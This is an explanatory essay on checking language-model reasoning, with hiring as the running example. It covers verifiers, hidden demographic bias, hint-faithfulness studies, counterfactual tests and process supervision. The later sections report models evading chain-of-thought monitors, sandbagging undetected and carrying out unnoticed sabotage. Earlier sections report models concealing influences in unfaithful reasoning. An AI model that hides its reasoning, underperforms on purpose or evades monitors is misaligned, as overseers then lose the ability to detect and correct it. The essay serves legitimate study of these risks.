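A verifier can do more than reread earlier steps if it has something to consult. *LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a system tested on Hong Kong court cases, first identifies the points in dispute and then reasons about them step by step. A separately trained verifier scores each step for correctness, for whether it advances the argument, and for whether it could still lead to the right judgment. The lowest of the three scores counts, so a relevant but false step can't pass because its average is high. If the score is below 0.5, the system classifies the error as one of eight types and applies a matching remedy, such as looking up the statute, tracing a claim back to the facts of the case, or recalculating compensation with a short Python program.

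| Version | Agreement with the court's decision |
|---|---|
| No verification or correction | 74.49% |
| Best of ten complete attempts, chosen by the trained verifier | 76.82% |
| Verification by a model with instructions but no special training | 78.12% |
| Full system | 80.27% |

Correcting individual steps worked better than choosing among ten finished arguments. Even a model without special training produced more than half of the gain, which is encouraging for an employer that can't train its own verifier. But the experiment did not compare correction with and without the outside material, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from looking things up.

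The trained verifier agreed with human labels on 85.7% of 160 reasoning steps. Those steps came from the training set, so agreement may be lower on new cases. The case descriptions may also have made the task easier, because GPT-4 had used the court's reasoning and judgment to add enough information to reach the court's decision. Legal experts and GPT-4 then checked that the descriptions didn't give the outcome away.

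### What a shared blind spot costs

The company's example applies the 60% catch rate to every wrong decision. Suppose instead that half of the 100 errors come from a bias that the check shares, such as undervaluing experience at small charities. The check would miss all 50 of those errors and catch 60% of the other 50, or 30, leaving 70. If code then reversed every flagged verdict, the 45 false alarms would become new errors, bringing the total to 115, compared with 100 without the check.

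A second check of the same kind wouldn't help much. It would miss the same 50 errors in the blind spot, and both checks would miss about 8 of the other 50, leaving 58. If the second check did not share the blind spot and caught 60% of the errors the first had missed, only 28 would be left. Either way, the company would have more false alarms to deal with, about 88 instead of 45 if the two checks raised them independently.

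*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often share errors. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice would have produced 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, even after allowing for company, between more accurate models. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become harder for another model to catch.

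Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. The models' differences from the human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Human mistakes may explain part of this correlation, because a wrong human rating would make every model appear to have the same error.

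Comparing two models' final verdicts can hide errors they share. If the only options are "interview" and "reject", the models must agree whenever both are wrong. The company would learn more by comparing their scores and summaries, which can be wrong in many different ways.

### Making errors less shared

Using another model as the verifier can reduce shared errors, but the choice of model matters. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports that models tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from their own family. The more alike two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's errors, and strong reasoning models benefited most from a verifier in another family. A separate verifier can also make results worse. In Yin's study, a model trained to detect four kinds of bias lowered the judges' accuracy in five of nine tests on other kinds of bias. A company could choose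 a verifier by running the original model and each candidate on files with known errors and counting how many errors both miss.

Running the checker in a separate context, as in Khan and Filkov's pipeline, prevents it from copying the draft or being influenced by the justification, but doesn't change the model's general tendencies.

Access to the original file helps a verification step catch errors that an earlier step introduced. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) emphasises that starting a new session and choosing what it may read are separate decisions. In tests on 47 software designs, each with three decisions deliberately left out, a new reviewer that also received the conversation behind the design found about one more of the missing decisions per document. The conversation made little difference to finding faults that were visible in the document itself.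 A multi-stage report took five times as much machine time as one directed review and found no more faults.

A test run in code is the least likely to share a language model's errors, but it only works where the company can state a rule exactly. For example, code can add up years of experience, but it can't determine whether that experience was relevant. If a model writes the program or extracts the dates, the model's errors can also carry over into the test.

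The same model can still check its own work usefully if it is given something it didn't have the first time. *VeriHarness* (2026), a verification system for long tasks, produces several attempts and has the verifier look up sources or repeat calculations to investigate where they differ. Because all the attempts may share an error, a separate model call challenges the claims they agree on. The verifier also uses human-written checks, which can reveal a requirement that every attempt missed.

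## Which biases leave no trace in the written steps?

Checking every step against the file can miss an unstated bias, because most files contain true facts that support either decision. Suppose Amina Yusuf has worked for charities for six years and never for a company. The model could accurately describe this as "deep experience in the sector" or as "limited exposure to commercial projects". If it tends to use the first description for some names and the second for others, the bias can be detected only by comparing records.

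Researchers who look for unfaithful reasoning rely on such comparisons. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) makes them using ordinary questions without planted hints. One warning sign it describes is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time, either of which might convince someone who had read only that one.

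### One résumé under two names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured how often language models recommended interviewing the same applicant under different names. They used real IT résumés and varied the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the results below are averages over the four.

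With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and the groups differed by about two percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps always favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

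Asking the commercial models to write brief reasoning before the answer removed the measurable racial gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet with its longer, trained reasoning switched on. It recommended Black applicants and women at rates 10 to 11 points higher, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same résumé. In both cases, its reasoning listed 20 years of experience, an engineering degree and leadership as strengths, and mentioned a background in government work and an unpolished format. It concluded that Williams's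 skills were transferable, but that Baker's lack of experience at a modern technology company might keep him out of the top tier.

Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence to mention in the reasoning. But chance would change about as many decisions in one direction as in the other, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points.

### Editing the model's activations

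Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the model. They worked with activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They ran invented scenarios about Black and White people through the model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that tracks race. For each new activation v, the edit is:

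v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far the activation lies along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the edit, every applicant has the same value, b, along that direction. The same edit was made for gender, at every layer and every token.

The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to less than 2.5 points in all cases and less than 1 point in most. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

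The edit also changed how many applicants passed. With the realistic prompt, Gemma-3 12B recommended 53.5% of applicants before the edit and 67.0% after it. Correcting the bias cannot explain this whole increase, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. The largest gap they report for any combination of model and prompt is 15 points, and raising one group to the level of the other would lift the average by only 7.5 points. The edit probably made this model more lenient in general, so an employer would have to recheck its pass rate. The employer would also need direct access to the model's activations, which providers of commercial models don't normally give customers.

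### Searching for biases nobody has named

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice. Their pipeline looks for details that change a model's decisions without appearing in its reasons:

1. A language model reads 30 cases, without seeing any decisions, and proposes details that might matter, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing.
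2. For each detail, another model writes two versions of a case, one that adds or strengthens the detail and one that removes or weakens it. A further model looks for unintended changes, and this check eliminated 42% of the proposed details.
3. The model under test decides both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. The pipeline discards a detail if the model cites it in more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.
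5. A statistical test determines whether the changes favour one version. The pipeline starts with a small sample and enlarges it for the details that remain.

The last step uses McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which the decision changed. Suppose a company runs 1,000 applications in two versions, and 65 pass only with a woman's name while 35 pass only with a man's. The difference in pass rates is (65 − 35)/1,000, or 3 percentage points. If the name had no effect, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. The approximate test statistic is (65 − 35)²/(65 + 35) = 9, and a value at least this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000. That would be convincing if the company tested only one detail, but someone who tests 100 should expect a few false alarms. The pipeline therefore divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of details tested. With 100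 details, the threshold for each is 0.05%, so this result would not be significant.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The table shows whom each model favoured without citing the reason, and by how many percentage points. A range means that several versions of the same test found the bias.

| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
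| Gemma 3 12B | Black applicants 3.3 | women 2.1; proficient English 3.5; formal writing 3.3 | minority applicants 4.9–5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | women 5.0 | proficient English 4.8; formal writing 4.4 | minority applicants 4.7–5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | women 2.9 | women 2.7–2.8; proficient English 2.1 | women 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | women 2.8–3.0; Black applicants 2.8–3.4 | women 1.5–1.7 | women 2.6–2.7; minority applicants 2.6–2.9 |
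| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black applicants 2.7–3.1 | women 2.1 | none found |
| QwQ-32B | women 3.1–3.7; Black applicants 3.5–5.1; Spanish speakers 4.0 | women 2.2; minority applicants 2.0–2.2 | women 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | women 2.8–5.1; Black applicants 3.0–3.7 | minority applicants 3.7–6.0; minority religions 3.7 | minority applicants 4.6 |

Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group. If the invented company's model had the same biases, Yusuf's name would be more likely to help than harm her. Bennett would then have the complaint, and her record would look just as sound.

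In one loan application, a janitor named Andre Thompson reported an income of $156,564. When the file described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income inconsistent with his job, raised possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. The suspicion is reasonable, so a reviewer who read only the rejection would probably agree with it. Claude cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the responses where ethnicity changed the decision.

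Since "unstated" here means cited in no more than 30% of those responses, an empty cell doesn't mean a model was unbiased. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the others. It raised one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes mentioned a person's heritage only to call it irrelevant, which the pipeline still counts as citing it.

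Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the pipeline can find a known bias by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants without mentioning this in its reasoning. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases. When the model stated the bias openly, the pipeline correctly discarded all 40.

Arcuschin and colleagues describe the effect sizes as lower bounds, since the strict test misses weak effects. The test probably does undercount the biases, but it may also exaggerate the size of those it finds, because an effect is more likely to pass when its estimate is high by chance. Some of the rewritten files may also have differed in more than the intended detail. But the hiring results are more credible because Karvonen and Marks had found the same direction of bias by hand on the same collection of résumés.

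### How often do reasoning models mention a hint?

In the hiring studies, nobody can be sure what influenced a single decision. Hint experiments make this easier to judge, because the researcher puts the influence into the prompt. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to *Lie to Me*, they found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

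*Lie to Me* then reports the same kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The hints pointed to a wrong answer and changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate had little to do with the size of the model, but it varied with the kind of hint:

| Source of the hinted answer | Reasoning acknowledged it |
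|---|---|
| an answer the model supposedly gave earlier | 35.5% |
| the opinion of a Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| an answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| what an automated grader expects | 77.7% |
| unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its earlier result, but the hints were more explicit, the definition of acknowledgment was broader, and the model may have changed. Classifying the same responses another way also gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how open a model is in general.

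A rough keyword search found a much larger difference between the reasoning and the final answer. About 87.5% of the chains of thought contained words associated with the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. There is little reason to discuss sources in a short answer to a multiple-choice question, so the difference may not reflect the suppression that the study infers.

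The influence of an applicant's name may be harder to detect than that of any of these hints. A model can weigh a professor's opinion in its written steps because the opinion explicitly supports an answer, which a name does not.

### Does longer reasoning reduce bias?

The brief reasoning in Karvonen and Marks's experiment sometimes removed a gap. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether more reasoning would remove more bias, using six biases known from human psychology: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias. Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it.

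The experiment used 30 short management scenarios, five for each bias, in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias. Seven models answered on a numbered scale, with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of reasoning where the model allowed it. Kraishan repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 12,350 calls. The bias score is:

s = k(μT − μC)/(n − 1)

Here μT and μC are the average answers to the triggering and neutral versions, and n is the number of options. The sign k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive s matches the usual human bias. On an 11-point scale, an s of 0.2 means the average answer moved by two options.

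Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. The average size of their bias was 0.031 higher, which chance could easily explain. The size of the bias did not reliably fall in any model as it reasoned for longer. Anchoring averaged 0.163 and was the only bias in the human direction. Framing reliably ran opposite to the human direction, at −0.336, so a check only for human-like bias would have missed it.

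The token limits were a poor guide to how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 tokens when it was allowed 8,192. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The reasoning lengths therefore covered a narrower range than the limits did, and the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning. It also didn't test race or gender.

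A more specific instruction may work better. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, and five scenarios are too few to establish the effect.

### When the reasoning has to be on the page

Emmons and colleagues (2025) take a more optimistic view of written reasoning, distinguishing two roles it can have. The text may be a rationalisation if the model can reach its answer without writing anything. But when the model needs intermediate results to reach the answer, it has to write them down, and a monitor can read them.

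Tests on Google's Gemini models used two kinds of hint. A simple hint gave a wrong answer outright, and a complex one gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them in the written steps. They seldom followed complex hints, and when they did, the written steps often showed it.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Simple hints made all of them choose the hinted answer more often. The rate at which models followed simple hints without saying so, minus how often they chose the hinted answer anyway, ranged from 3% for two open models to 38% for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, this rate fell close to zero for most models. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 17%, though it received a different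 kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but nearly always said so.

These results support Emmons and colleagues, though Dhoot and colleagues themselves raise a reservation. A model that ignores a complex hint may be unable to work it out silently, or it may be less likely to use a planted answer when it has to write out the calculation.

They also measured how much written reasoning helped each model decode the hints, by subtracting its accuracy when answering immediately from its accuracy with reasoning. For multiplying large numbers, the difference was at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8 but 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5. A task that forces one model to write out its reasoning may not force another, so a company would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed models. Models often mentioned hints that they could have decoded silently, which is encouraging,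 but the task did not require them to.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that inserted mistakes had more effect on harder tasks, as in Lanham and colleagues' tests. Gemma-2-9B carried a mistake through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its accuracy on the unaltered questions fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 57.9%.

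But reasoning that a model needs can still be incomplete, as *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) and Arcuschin and colleagues point out.

### Is scoring an applicant such a task?

The written reasoning probably isn't needed for most of the decision. The models in Karvonen and Marks's experiment could decide whether to interview a candidate with just a yes or no. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), an analysis of earlier results, found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. On a broad set of exam questions, it helped only with the mathematical ones. Rating Yusuf's leadership is not much like those problems, though adding up her years of experience is closer.

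Even there, the argument applies only to the part that needs calculation. Recognising "Amina" as a woman's name needs no calculation, so the name resembles a simple hint. The model could write out every date in Yusuf's career correctly, and her first name could still affect whether it counts two years at a small charity as relevant.

The company could find out which criteria need written reasoning by scoring the same files with and without it and comparing both sets of scores with those of experienced recruiters. If the reasoning doesn't bring the leadership scores closer to the recruiters', the company has little reason to think the model needed it to score leadership.

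### A counterfactual test for each step

A counterfactual test doesn't depend on what the text mentions. The company can apply it to each step in turn:

1. Choose one detail and change it wherever it appears. A new name also requires a matching email address and pronouns. Code can compare the two files to confirm that everything else is the same.
2. Keep the model, the settings and the company's real prompt fixed. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias until they added realistic details, so a test with a simplified prompt could be falsely reassuring.
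3. Run each version several times, to measure how much the outputs vary when nothing changes.
4. Starting with the summary, compare the difference between versions with the variation within each version. The first step where the versions differ by more than chance would explain is where the detail first has a visible effect.
5. Give the later steps identical earlier outputs under both names, to see whether they add a difference of their own.

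Suppose the company runs Yusuf's file 20 times under each name. The runs first differ at the summary, which contains "helped run" in 14 of the 20 runs under her name and 5 of the 20 under Bennett's. The average leadership score is 2.6 for Yusuf and 3.3 for Bennett, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group. The standard error of the gap is √(0.8²/20 + 0.8²/20), or about 0.25. The gap of 0.7 is nearly three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

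The company then gives the scoring call the same "led a team" summary under both names to check whether the name directly affects the score, as with the swapped justifications. If the gap disappears, the company should repair the summary step. When the model writes everything in a single call, the company can make this comparison only if its software lets it supply the beginning of the model's reply.

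All of this concerns one file. To find out whether the model treats names differently in general, the company would repeat the test on hundreds of files and count the changes in each direction, as in McNemar's test. It should compare scores as well as verdicts, since changing the name can lower an applicant's total from 15 to 13 without changing the verdict if the pass mark is 12.

### What the test misses

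The test covers only the details that somebody thought to change. Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline widens the search by using a model to propose biases, but it doesn't test any that the model fails to propose. People can add others. Recruiters, for instance, might suggest career breaks or a postcode associated with poverty.

Removing names from résumés can also leave proxies for race. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés, saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but the gap shrank greatly when the researchers edited the race direction, which they had derived from other texts. This suggests the models were responding to race.

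A proxy can also weaken the name test. If Yusuf's file lists a Somali students' association, that entry remains when the company changes her name to Claire Bennett. The entry still indicates her background, so the two outputs may agree even though the model would have treated an applicant without it differently. Changing the association as well would remove that indication, but it might also remove evidence of leadership.

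The same difficulty affects QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers. In one pair of résumés, the favoured version also gained experience of translating documents, a real skill though the advertisement didn't ask for it. A follow-up test suggested that the preference went beyond languages in general and had an ethnic or cultural component. The counterfactual test can show that Spanish raises the score, but the employer still has to decide whether Spanish should count in the candidate's favour.

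## What happens when a model is trained on the steps that reviewers read?

So far, the invented company has used its model without further training. It could also train the model on its recruiters' opinions of the steps. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, each output receives a score (the reward), and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns depends on whether the reward is based on the result or the steps.

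### Two mistakes and a right answer

Suppose the model has to work out Amina Yusuf's years of experience. Her first job ran from January 2016 to January 2020 and her second from January 2019 to January 2022. The jobs overlap by a year, so the right total is six. The model writes:

1. The first job lasted three years.
2. The second job lasted three years.
3. The jobs did not overlap, so the total is 3 + 3 = 6.

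Step 1 is a year short and step 3 ignores the overlap, but the two errors cancel, so the total is correct. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, so it would give this solution full marks and reinforce ignoring overlaps. The model would then get the total wrong for an applicant whose overlapping dates it read correctly. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, which exposes both mistakes.

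Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found solutions that reached the right answer through wrong steps. In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", doubled the 6 and correctly answered 12.

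Researchers at DeepMind trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. One learned from its own solutions that had reached the right answer, and the other learned to imitate solutions written by people. The researchers also trained reward models, which predict how good a solution is and can be used to pick the best of many attempts. An outcome reward model learned from final answers. A process reward model learned from 9,856 step labels, which came from people marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

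| Training | How the system chose among 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

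The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the model that had learned from human solutions made fewer mistakes in the steps leading to right answers. The last column is imprecise, partly because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and rise to 31.7% if one annotator was enough. Recruiters would probably disagree at least as much about a leadership score.

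The outcome reward model also judged steps surprisingly well. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can be an effective way to get a high rating.

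Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more feedback on harder problems, with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model, built on GPT-4, estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates:

score = p1 · p2 · … · pT

One doubtful step is therefore enough to give a solution a low score. If the model gave the three steps about Yusuf's experience probabilities of 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2, the solution would score 0.019.

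When this model chose among many attempts at each of 500 test problems, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer, a higher share than for an outcome reward model or a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process model reached 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, the researchers also ran a smaller comparison that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions, with labels from the large process model, and process supervision again did better.

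They used the rewards to rank finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The results therefore show that step labels can produce a better judge, but not that they make a model's reasoning better or more honest. Uesato and colleagues did train the model that wrote the solutions, using a process reward model. Wrong final answers fell from 14.1% to 12.9%, while the share of right answers that contained a wrong step hardly changed, going from 3.5% to 3.8%.

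### Where step labels come from

Labels from people are expensive, so later researchers looked for automatic ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method called Math-Shepherd, in which a model continues an unfinished solution many times. The label for the latest step is the share of those continuations that reach the known answer:

label = (continuations that reach the known answer) / (all continuations)

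Scoring a step by the share of continuations that reach the correct answer can give some credit to a false step. After the false step "The first job lasted three years", a continuation normally reaches the correct answer, six, only by making a second mistake that cancels the first. If two of eight continuations do so, the false step gets 0.25 instead of 0. The method also needs a known answer, which the company does not have for leadership.

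Even in mathematics, "a correct step" is hard to define. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one with two conditions. The answer must be right if every step is correct, and it must be wrong if any step is incorrect. The solution about Yusuf's experience doesn't meet the second condition, because it has two false steps and a right answer.

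A proof checker labels steps more reliably than another model does. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to label steps, and then trains a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language. This method doesn't work for judgements such as "shows leadership", which nobody can write as a statement that Lean could prove.

A step judge trained on mathematics is also unlikely to be much use in hiring. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that process reward models typically failed on mathematics problems harder than those in two standard collections. They also did worse than language models that were simply told to criticise each step.

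According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), when a model carries out a task through a series of actions, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. Researchers therefore estimate each action's correctness from the eventual outcome, which brings back the weakness of outcome supervision. A learned judge of steps can also be gamed, because the model in training may find outputs that score well without being good. The paper instead proposes that code check each step against a declared format, but this check would not settle whether Yusuf deserves a 2 for leadership.

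Shi's legal system shows that people can label some steps outside mathematics, but a court had already decided those cases. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Hiring has no such measure, so by that advice it needs process feedback, but the step labels in hiring are themselves matters of opinion.

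Developers of reasoning models have generally rewarded results. OpenAI writes that it uses reinforcement learning to train its o-series models to reason. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out an advantage of not rewarding or penalising the reasoning text directly. The text may then contain information that training discourages the model from showing in its output, such as an intention to misbehave.

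### Better reasons or better wording

Suppose the company's recruiters rate the justifications, and the company trains the model on their ratings. Because the pipeline writes each score before its justification, training can raise the ratings by improving the justifications without changing the scores. Training might also shift the scores towards ones that are easy to defend, such as a 3 for anyone with some experience.

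Training is more likely to improve the score if the model writes the justification before the score. Recruiters might mark down justifications that ignore relevant evidence. The model could then learn to quote more of the file and base its score on more of the evidence. Whether the score improves depends on how much the model uses the justification when scoring.

Training could also make the outcome worse by hiding the bias without removing it. Suppose the original justification says that Yusuf "helped run a team", which a reviewer can compare with the file. After training, it says that she ran a team of six but that the file does not show whether she set its budget or goals. This is true, and recruiters prefer it, but the score is still 2, while the same file under Claire Bennett's name gets a 4. The mismatch between the justification and the file was the only visible sign of the bias, and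 training has removed it.

A counterfactual test can distinguish these results, but the ratings alone cannot. Suppose recruiters approve of 60% of the justifications before training and 90% afterwards. Suppose also that, before training, changing the name moved the average leadership score by 0.7 points. If that gap falls to 0.2, the decisions have also become less biased. If it stays at 0.7, training has changed the justifications but not this bias. The company should keep some of these tests out of the training, because a model could learn to treat the names used in training alike and still respond to others.

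The same pressure can arise without training. If the company tries 20 prompts and keeps the one whose justifications reviewers like best, it is also selecting for persuasive text.

Ought's safety argument for supervising the process also applies to training. Uesato and colleagues describe how an assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction could earn more reward by steering people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action when it happens, a later change in their preferences brings that action no extra reward. Lightman and colleagues call process supervision inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) makes the same claim but adds that nobody knows how far the results extend beyond mathematics.

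This argument is about which behaviour the reward encourages. It does not show that the written reasoning is faithful, because people may endorse reasoning that is plausible but does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that most of a model's reasoning may happen in its activations and that the written steps need not represent it, except in strictly modular systems. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising visible signs of bad intent in a model's reasoning can remove those signs without stopping the misbehaviour.

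### What developers let graders read

Because of this risk, some developers try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that, under one guideline, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. The guidelines do not cover the use of finished models.

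OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally been shown the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. These graders were language models whose scores affected the reward. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

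Hiding the reasoning from graders removes the direct pressure on it, but indirect pressure may remain. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so habits it learns for one could spread to the other. The evidence was reassuring at first. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the largest scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it needed more computing.

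OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes went unnoticed while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning.

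The model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports decreases in OpenAI's standard evaluations as well as in tests that encouraged evasion. Another passage, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and says it appears across most output lengths.

OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Astra could have received fewer flags because it misbehaved less or, if the flags depended on its reasoning, because that reasoning revealed less. The lower count is more reassuring if the misbehaviour would also be visible in the model's actions.

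Astra's decline may have causes other than training on the reasoning, since Astra is more capable than Sol and its design may differ too. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as using looped transformers, which reuse the same layers. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason in ways that people cannot read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

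OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before release. OpenAI has also released some of its tests so that other developers can report comparable results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Apollo plans to publish its findings, although OpenAI may ask it to withhold confidential evidence.

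Employers that buy access to a model usually cannot see how the developer trained it, which is another reason for them to repeat their own tests with each new version.

### Training for faithfulness

Researchers have also tried to make models more faithful, for example by training them to state what influenced their answers. When a hint changes a model's answer, they train the model on reasoning that states this. Turpin and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained this way usually also reported using new kinds of hint, even after reinforcement learning had rewarded it for following them.

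A second approach trains the model to answer consistently whether or not the hint is there. Let x be the plain question, x⁺ the same question with a hint, and y the reasoning and answer that the model writes for x. Training then reduces

loss = −log P(y | x⁺)

This makes the model more likely to respond to the hinted question as it did to the plain one. The method doesn't require a known right answer, so it is attractive for judgments such as leadership scores. But if y is wrong or biased for some other reason, the model learns to repeat y anyway. Chua and colleagues (2024) found that training GPT-3.5 against one bias also reduced other biases that the training had not covered, but by less.

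If the model learned to admit that Yusuf's name had lowered her score, a reviewer could correct the score, but only if they noticed the admission. She would not need the admission if consistency training taught the model to give the same score with and without her name. Removing the name in code is simpler and more certain, so consistency training would be more useful for details that code cannot remove cleanly, such as writing style.

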